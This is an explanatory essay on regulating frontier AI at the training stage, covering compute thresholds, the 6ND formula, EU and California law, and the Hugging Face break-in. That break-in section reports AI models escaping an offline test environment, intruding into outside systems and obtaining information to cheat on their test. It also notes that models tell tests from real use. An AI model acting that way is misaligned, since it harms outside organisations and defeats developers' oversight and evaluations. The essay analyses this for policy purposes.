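# Regulating AI at the Training Stage: Why It Is Harder to Evade, and How Size Thresholds Pick Out the Models Covered

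## How a large AI model is made, and where a law can reach it

Several governments have written laws for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, interpret images and operate a computer. Such a law has to specify whether its duties begin when a company trains a model, when it releases the model, or when somebody uses it. It also has to define which models it covers, since most AI models are far too weak to justify the paperwork. The European Union, California and New York all do this with a threshold on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Both choices affect how easily a developer can fall outside the law, deliberately or not.

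A large AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers. Programmers set up a neural network, which is made of layers of connected simple processing units, and run a training procedure that adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs improve. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Most of them are connection strengths, or "weights", and people often use that word for the whole list. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. It is weak by current standards, but it remains a convenient worked example because OpenAI published the figures behind it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that leading developers have since become reluctant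 to share even basic details of this sort.

### From chips to customers

A developer first needs chips, often tens of thousands of them for a leading model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the data, labour and computing for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent from a cloud company, on which a law can also place duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its data. A law could therefore make cloud companies identify their customers and report very large jobs. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set out to do this for foreign customers and also required reports on large computing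 clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The developer next gathers text, mostly from public sources, filters it, and cuts it into tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered one large web archive from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The legal questions at this stage concern copyright and privacy, and they arise for small models as much as for large ones, so the EU's AI Act requires a copyright policy from providers of general-purpose models of any size.

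Then the developer starts pre-training. The model receives some text and predicts the next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeated over billions or trillions of tokens, this produces what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "base model", with general knowledge and abilities but little polish. Pre-training is often the most computationally intensive stage of development. Only the developer, and its cloud company if it has one, need know that the run is happening. A law can require the developer to notify a regulator and to guard the weights against theft. The AI Act already gives developers two weeks to notify the regulator when a model crosses its compute threshold or is going to. This is workable because a company has to budget for the chips months ahead, so it knows when a run of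 this size is coming.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring method grades them, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored well. The 2026 edition of the safety report attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer pre-training. Post-training also makes it harder to decide who holds the legal duties, because one company can fine-tune a base model that another company made. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a heavily fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model.

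Before release, and sometimes during training, the developer's staff and outside specialists test the model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. A law can require these tests, specify who runs them, or demand the results. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the British and American government institutes currently test models before release by agreement with the companies. The 2026 safety report warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

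A company may use a finished model internally long before any customer sees it. The most consequential form of this internal deployment is using the model to automate AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer could disclose at this stage: what the model can do, what the company uses it for, which safeguards are in place, and who oversees it. The developer could disclose some of this to the public and some privately to a regulator.

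It is often unclear whether existing laws cover internal deployment. Many duties begin when a company "deploys" a system or places it "on the market", and a company that uses a model only internally may do neither. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that outsiders get no signal that internal use is happening, and that an internal model can change continuously, without the numbered versions to which a regulator could tie an inspection. For the EU, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats coverage as an open question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found more grounds for coverage in a survey of over 20 legal texts. Most leave room to read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release, and some mention internal use explicitly. But a broad reading is a weak basis for enforcement because the company's lawyers will argue for the narrow one, so a legislature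 that wants to cover internal use would do better to write it into the definition.

Developers release models in two main ways. In a paid service, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards later, or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately. Safeguards are then easier to remove, and nobody can recall the copies. A law can require published documentation, test results or a permit at release, and for a paid service it can also require incident reports and corrections afterward. For open weights, duties that begin only after publication come too late to stop the model from spreading.

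The last group is the customers, who include firms that build products on the model and the people who use those products. The 2026 safety report estimates that almost a billion people worldwide use general-purpose AI. At this stage, a law can regulate the activity itself. A hiring tool can discriminate whether its underlying model is large or small, so Heim and Koessler argue that rules for applications should depend on the type of use, not on training compute. Liability and criminal law also apply at this stage, after harm has happened.

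### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The term often causes confusion because chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rating to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

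Nobody has to put a meter on the chips to get a total for a training run. A simple approximation does the job:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which makes a prediction, each parameter is multiplied by an incoming number and the result is added to a running sum, so the whole model performs 2N operations. The backward pass, which works back from the error to find out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for code, explains that this is because the computer must calculate the effects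 of both the weights and the inputs at each layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token.

For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. So:

6 × (174.6 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

A single A100 running at its full rated speed would need about 32 years for that. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

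The formula's largest omission is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. OpenAI ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute for the models in question. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer, so the error is larger for models that train on very long documents. Still, when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, a 10% error matters only to a developer whose model is very close to a threshold.

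Using the wrong value for N causes a bigger error. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network, so N means the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high.

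Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a small model trained on enough data can also have a large total. Qwen3-4B, in the same table, has 4 billion parameters, less than a fortieth as many as GPT-3. But it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP is nearly three times that of GPT-3.

The compute used in post-training has to be added separately. Fine-tuning takes the same six operations per parameter for each extra token. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token, because the model must first generate the answers it then learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate them, and then the usual training compute. With 2N operations for each forward pass and 6N for training, where N is the number of parameters,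 that makes about 10N for every token the model generates. People disagree about how much of this compute should count towards a legal threshold.

Inference compute is the arithmetic spent on running the trained model. Producing one token takes roughly one forward pass, or 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, which is about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3. Pistillo and colleagues quote a similar estimate and conclude that training GPT-3 took as much compute as a trillion inferences. A billion people would reach that total by generating a thousand tokens each, which is a page or two of text. The inference compute of a popular model can therefore exceed its training compute, and a threshold on training compute does not count inference.

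### What a threshold does in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a developer has extra legal duties. Rijo reports that the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 and that California and New York set theirs at 10^26. GPT-3 falls below the EU threshold by a factor of about thirty. A company can work out whether its model will exceed a threshold before training begins, because the calculation uses two numbers that it must settle by then anyway.

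Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds based on training compute, call it a "very crude proxy" for risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each link is loose. They conclude that training compute should serve as an initial filter. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold should have to tell the regulator about it and examine it properly, and the safety measures required should depend on the findings. A few precautions can come earlier, such as protecting the weights from theft during testing, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

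Other fields of law already use thresholds to decide when a closer assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the expensive study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform that large may be harmless, and the threshold only determines who must do the assessment. The AI Act is partly similar. It presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to show that it does not.

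A size threshold also keeps small organisations outside the law's scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a rental price they considered optimistic and left out salaries and earlier experiments. At those prices, a university laboratory will not cross either threshold by accident, though prices fall as chips improve.

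A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of what it took to train. The line might be whether the model gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Several developers have written such lines into their safety policies. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has a list of Critical Capability Levels. A capability threshold is much closer to what a legislature cares about, but it is slow and expensive to apply, testers can disagree about the result, and nobody can test a model before it exists.

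Heim and Koessler would therefore first use compute to decide which models get a close look, then use capability tests to decide what happens to them. Catching a harmless model is the less serious error, because the developer loses some money and time on reports and tests. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, the developer has no duty to test it, and the regulator may not learn that it exists.

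## Choosing the stage: why duties at training are harder to avoid than duties at release

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the legislature also has to decide when their duties begin. The case for starting at training, rather than waiting until the public first gets access at release, is mostly practical. A company can postpone a release, limit it to a few partners or skip it, and still get a great deal of use out of the model, but someone has to train the model before the company can use it.

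### Why a large training run is hard to hide or shrink

The argument has four premises, and some are much stronger than others.

First, a large training run needs scarce, expensive and bulky equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. A regulator looking for possible training sites can therefore start with a short list of buildings and the sales records of a few suppliers. Smuggled chips leave no such records, and Barnett singles them out as a particular concern.

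The second premise is that few organisations can pay for all this, so a regulator with a small staff can get to know each of them.

A developer also knows in advance that it will do a large training run and roughly how much compute the run will take, so a duty can begin before the model exists. But a company can decide to release a model at short notice, and without an earlier duty the regulator may learn of the release only when the public does.

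The last premise is that a developer who uses much less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which also poses less risk. Heim and Koessler call training compute "relatively robust to circumvention attempts" for this reason. Most ways of avoiding a rule don't involve this trade-off. For example, a firm that moves its profits to a tax haven still keeps them.

This premise is the weakest of the four because it holds only for a given model design and training method. With better methods, a developer can get the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress, not circumvention. That fairly describes the motive, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is unregulated whatever the motive was. The premise also gives little protection near the threshold, since a company planning a training run 5% above it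 can plan one just below it instead and lose almost no capability. The legislature therefore has to set the threshold low enough that it can accept leaving a model just under it unregulated.

### What a release trigger misses

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can run on a single cluster of only a few. A developer can therefore use a finished model internally without customers or any new purchase that an outsider might notice. If the developer uses the model to write software or do AI research, it may get much of the commercial benefit before a release-based duty begins.

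Release can also happen by degrees. A developer might give access to one partner under contract, a few hundred testers, or government agencies. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to identify every use that may count as "deployment". If lawyers have to work out whether a duty has begun, a cautious company will count a partner trial that a less cautious one would leave out. The start of a very large training run is much easier to date, although the experiments that lead up to it make the exact start slightly unclear.

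A thief could also take a usable copy of a model's weights partway through training. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A duty to protect the weights that began at release would come too late to prevent this theft, and nobody could recall the copies afterwards, as with an open-weight release.

Barnett goes further and argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because nobody can reliably verify that all copies of a model are gone. He has in mind rival states that need to convince one another. A national regulator that can send inspectors and question employees under oath would have an easier job, but would also struggle to prove that no copy exists.

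Timing also affects what a regulator can realistically ask for. If it demands better security or a different test plan before training, the company can adjust its budget. Just before release, the same demand delays a product on which the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company will fight it much harder.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Until recently, the claim that a model could cause harm before release was mostly hypothetical. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary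 server for software packages and used it to get online. They then used further flaws and login credentials to enter Hugging Face's infrastructure, where they obtained information that let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A duty that began at release would never have applied to the prototype. Rules on how people use AI would not have helped either, because no customer was involved. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic said the same month that its Claude models had also got out of test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations.

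The incident is good evidence that a release trigger leaves a gap, but weaker evidence that any particular training-stage duty would have closed it. The models would still have escaped if OpenAI had notified a regulator on the first day of training. The relevant duties would have covered how well the developer isolates the test environment, who watches the models while they work, and how quickly somebody can stop them. Even those duties would have applied to the prototype only if its training compute was above the legal threshold.

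### What current laws require before release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts its first such run, and remains one afterwards. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under the law, none of which is to tell the state that a run has started.

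The table compares the main SB 53 duties with the EU's notification rule, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed SB 1047.

| Duty | Law | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | SB 53, large developers | Once the developer has started a run above 10^26 |
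| Report critical safety incidents; give staff a way to raise concerns | SB 53, all frontier developers | Once the developer has started a run above 10^26 |
| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | SB 53, large developers | Normally every three months, with or without a release |
| Publish a transparency report on the model | SB 53 | Before deployment |
| Tell the federal government about planned or ongoing development, and about weight security | Executive Order 14110, revoked | From the planning stage |
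| Write a safety protocol and build the means for a full shutdown | SB 1047, vetoed | Before training |

The EU's remaining duties for these models fall on the provider and cover evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. It is an open question whether a company owes them for a model it has trained and uses internally but has not put on the market. The EU's notification rule is the clearest example still in force of a duty that begins with the training run. The revoked American order went further by also covering planned runs.

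The SB 53 duties apply before release, but the threshold for reporting an incident is high. The National Law Review's list of reportable incidents covers harm from a catastrophic risk, access to a model's weights by outsiders, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The law counts harm as catastrophic only on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. A break-in that injures nobody fits this list poorly, although a lawyer might argue that the clause on deception covers it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", so his office evidently thought the existing wording was not enough.

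### Two proposals to move duties earlier

OpenAI asked for a change to SB 53 on 22 August, a month after it disclosed the break-in. According to Engadget, the company wants the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation". Developers would have to watch for signs that a model could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls.

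Companies rarely request a duty that starts this early. Engadget calls the request a reversal because OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Diario TI more cautiously notes that in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but never named the bill. Either way, the request is narrow, since it describes conduct close to what OpenAI's models had just done and would leave the monitoring to the developer.

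California's own proposal is broader. A state agency, advised by four outside experts, published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

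UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would assess models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would be a large change from SB 53, under which the state mostly reads what developers choose to write. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A rule that applied only at release would not produce that figure, because the work is entirely internal.

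Verification has its own problem because the developer normally chooses and pays the verifier. At a state hearing, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The California panel suggests that state officials could assign the evaluations instead.

The recommendations still need legislation, and California's lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Existing state law sets rules for AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier version of SB 53 did require independent audits from 2030, but the bill's supporters dropped that requirement to meet opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. The November proposal would therefore bring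 back a stronger form of a requirement the legislature gave up a year earlier.

### Evidence from diesel tax

There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers avoid late duties more than early ones, because the laws are too new. Tax collection offers an older test of a similar idea. American states tax diesel for road use, and in the early 1980s they were split almost evenly between collecting the tax from retail stations and from wholesale distributors. Over the following decades, many states moved collection away from the stations and towards the large suppliers that hold fuel at bulk terminals.

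In textbook economics, this change should not matter. Whoever hands over the money, the price adjusts and the same people bear the cost. That stops being true if some businesses can evade the tax more easily than others. Suppose filling stations owe the tax and hide part of their sales. Competition will push them to pass some of the savings on to drivers, so the pump price rises by less than the tax. The 2013 working paper by Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, gives a simple version, in which all stations are alike and new ones can open freely:

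effective tax per gallon = t × (1 − e/q)

Here t is the official tax, q is the number of gallons a station sells, and e is the number it hides. If the tax is 20 cents and the station hides one gallon in ten, the pump price includes only 18 cents of tax. Researchers can therefore see evidence of evasion in prices, even though they cannot observe the hidden sales.

States made the change in different years, so the economists could compare prices and tax receipts around each switch. They found that more of the tax reached the pump price when collection moved upstream. The published version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), also reports that revenue rose when states collected from wholesalers, and calls evasion "the likely explanation". States did not choose their systems at random, so something else could have changed too, but the sudden shifts at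 the date of the switch make that less likely.

Checking each business has a fixed cost, so it costs less to check terminals than filling stations, which are far more numerous. The working paper reports 1,343 terminals nationwide. The parallel with AI is valid but limited. An agency can monitor a few companies that train very large models far more easily than the millions of people and firms that use those models.

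But this comparison is between training and use. The company that trains a model usually also releases it, so moving a duty from release to training does not reduce the number of companies to watch. The diesel study therefore supports placing duties on developers instead of users, but it is much weaker evidence about when those duties should start. A better comparison for timing is a fuel tax collected only at filling stations. It would miss diesel that a supplier burned in its own trucks, much as a release-based rule misses a model that a developer uses internally.

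Collecting a tax early also makes some kinds of cheating easier. Heating oil and road diesel are nearly the same liquid, but only road diesel is taxed. A supplier several steps from the filling station can falsely claim that a delivery is for heating or for another state, which the station itself could hardly do. Before 1993, misreported uses cost governments an estimated 25% to 30% of diesel tax revenue. Governments responded by requiring red dye in untaxed fuel, so that inspectors could check for it in a truck's tank. Early collection thus worked alongside checks later in the supply chain. An AI developer likewise cannot know during training every use customers will make of the model, and a regulator who reads only the developer's declarations will miss problems that arise later.

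The stakes differ too. A state that misses some tax can often recover it with a penalty. It cannot do that with stolen weights.

### Scherer's objection

The strongest case against early regulation predates the current laws. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Scherer gave four reasons why regulators would struggle to control AI research before harm occurred. Research could be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It could be diffuse, with people in distant places working on one component. It could be discrete, with people designing separate components at different times and places without coordinating. And it could be opaque, because a developer can keep a system's inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer them.

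Scherer compared this with the main public dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution. These required large plants that only governments and big corporations could afford, with workers on site, so regulators could easily tell who was creating the risk and where. AI seemed to need fewer resources. Scherer cited a 2009 remark that institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research, and thought even this overstated what was needed.

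That was reasonable at the time, but it no longer describes training at the frontier. A run on tens of thousands of chips is more like the industrial plants in Scherer's comparison than a college project. It is again fairly easy to find out who is training a model and where, at least for the largest runs. If distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, becomes practical at that scale, the location will again become harder to find.

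The rest of the objection has held up better. The people who work on a model can still be anywhere. Developers still build on components that others made, including software libraries, public datasets and other companies' base models, so the firm with the dangerous final product may never have done a large training run itself. AI systems have probably become more opaque, since a model's behaviour now depends on billions of numbers that even its makers cannot understand just by reading them.

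Scale also did not change research in the narrower sense of developing better methods. A few people with modest computing power can begin work on a new training technique, and the result may be a short document. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some of this research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and concedes that enforcement could be difficult. It would be harder still if AI systems did the research. The argument for early duties is therefore good for large training runs but poor for research in general, so a law that treats "AI research and development" as one activity will be easy to enforce for training and very hard to enforce for research.

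Scherer also doubted that it would be enough for governments to wait for harm and leave the courts to deal with it. A system that keeps learning after release may do something its designers could not have foreseen. If courts think it unfair to hold the designers responsible, the victims may get no compensation.

### Objections from use and from research

A different objection is that harm depends on what people do with a model, and that most of what matters about an AI product depends on where somebody installs it. The same system might help one person debug a hospital's software and another attack it. On this view, the law should regulate hiring, medicine, policing and crime, and leave training alone.

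The objection is right for many harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, but it is weaker for two kinds of case. The first is when models do damage without any outside user, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The second is when the authorities can't find the user, which they must do for rules on use to work. Finding the user is difficult once anyone with a few GPUs can run a copy privately. Early duties are for these cases, and they can coexist with ordinary rules on use.

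The other complaint is that early duties burden research. Before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so the developer has to prepare for dangers that may not exist. Researchers also change their plans constantly, and requiring approval for each change would slow harmless work too. A California Assembly analysis quotes a warning that measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave it too late to act.

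How much this matters depends on the duty. Sending a notice costs a company very little compared with the tens of millions of dollars it is already spending on a run. Protecting the weights costs more, but companies have their own reasons to do that. Independent testing during training could cause significant delays, especially if the tester needs deep access and the company has to wait for results. A rule that forbids a run until a regulator approves it would be the greatest burden.

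SB 1047, a California bill formally titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, fell somewhere in the middle. It would have required a written safety protocol and a working shutdown mechanism before training began, but would not have made the developer prove that a model was safe before it existed. A legislature worried about research could sensibly limit pre-training duties to notice, security and containment, and leave detailed judgments about capability until there is a model to test.

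### Two conditions

Whatever duties a law imposes during training, it can only work if the threshold separates the dangerous models from the rest. Barnett states two conditions for this:

1. Advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train.
2. Models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

Barnett has a much stricter system in mind than any current law. Governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check on one another. A single missed run could defeat the purpose of such a ban, whereas under a reporting law it would leave the regulator uninformed about one model, which is a less serious failure. Barnett says that full monitoring may not suit systems based on liability or on company reports.

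Even so, the conditions are useful for assessing ordinary laws. The first is only partly met at present. Frontier models need large clusters, which are conspicuous, but a regulator still needs legal authority to ask how they are used. In the United States, no general federal duty to report such clusters survives from the 2023 order.

The second condition is harder to check, partly because developers below the line have no duty to test their models, so the law produces little evidence about the models presumed safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing a sample of the strongest models below the line each year. This testing would matter more as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute, or to make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each task, which could make it dangerous without further training.

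## Choosing the measure: parameters, training compute, capability tests or company size

A size threshold works only if the models below it are harmless, so a legislature needs a measure that rises with danger. A regulator must also be able to apply that measure early. These needs conflict because tests reveal the most about a model but can't be run until it exists.

Heim and Koessler compare possible measures on six criteria. A good measure should track risk, be easy to calculate, and be hard to avoid without giving up capability. A developer should know it before training, and outsiders should be able to check it. It should also rise with the developer's costs, so that small organisations stay out of scope. They rate eleven measures, five of which appear in the table.

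| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to avoid | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
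| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and Heim and Koessler call them a first pass. Although both advocate using training compute, they rate it only medium for tracking risk, below capability tests. They prefer it as a first filter because it does well on all the other criteria.

The number of users is the easiest measure to rule out as a first filter. A company knows it only after release, and it is close to zero for a model the company keeps to itself. The prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had no customers.

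### Parameters

The number of parameters is the most literal measure of a model's size, and anyone who has the weights can count them. The EU uses this number in the AI Act's *Recital 98*, one of the explanatory passages that come before the law's binding articles. Under this recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general, meaning that it can competently do many different tasks. In self-supervision, the data supplies its own answers, as when a model predicts the next token and is then shown the actual one.

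The one-billion-parameter figure therefore helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. The heavier duties, for models with systemic risk, depend mainly on training compute. The European Commission (2025) also used compute to define general-purpose models in its guidelines of July 2025. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that total, so the recital and the guidelines can classify a small model differently. The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions, depending on whether a model shows "significant generality", which they do not define, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations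 for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Having a billion parameters is a reasonable rough sign that a model is not a single-purpose tool, but parameter count is a poor sign of danger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, shows why. They studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. After training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, they concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. By this standard, the large models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

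The team then trained a model called Chinchilla to check the prediction. It had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and more than four times the training tokens. The formula gives them similar totals:

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, against 60% for Gopher, and it did better on most other tests too. A legal threshold at 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, the stronger model.

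A parameter threshold would also be cheap to avoid. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and costs roughly a quarter as much to run. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could train a smaller model on more text, lose little or no capability, and save money on every answer.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem, because their parameters can be counted in two ways. Trinity Large is larger than GPT-3 by its total parameter count, but less than a tenth the size by the count of parameters active on each token. Neither count is right, because the model doesn't use most of its parameters for any one token but does need them across a whole task. A developer can also prune a finished model by deleting connections that contribute little. Heim and Koessler note that this lowers the parameter count without necessarily lowering the capability or the risk.

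### Training compute

Training compute handles the first of these problems better because it accounts for training tokens as well as parameters. Gopher and Chinchilla used almost equal amounts of it but were not equally capable, so models trained with about the same compute can differ in ability.

The evidence for using compute comes from scaling laws, which are regular patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that, with a sensible balance of parameters and data, loss falls as a power of compute:

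L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. A 20% increase in compute reduces the loss by about 1%. That is why it makes little sense to argue over whether a threshold should be 1.0 or 1.2 × 10^25, and why the laws work in factors of ten.

A legislature cares about risk rather than loss, and the links from loss to ability and from ability to risk are looser. On some tasks, performance fell as models got larger, then rose as they got larger still. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

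Training compute does well on the other criteria. It is known in advance, and a cloud company can check it. Because it is a single number, two regulators can compare models without first agreeing on a capability test. It also doesn't go out of date the way a test does when every new model gets full marks.

How hard a training compute threshold is to avoid depends on what counts toward the total. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a rule that counted only the final training run, and left out discarded branches and repeated work, would let developers exclude much of their development process.

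### Hooker's critique

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work.

Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models keep overtaking big ones. On a public leaderboard she tracked, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques applied after pre-training, none of which needs much extra compute. A new architecture could change the relationship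 between compute and performance again.

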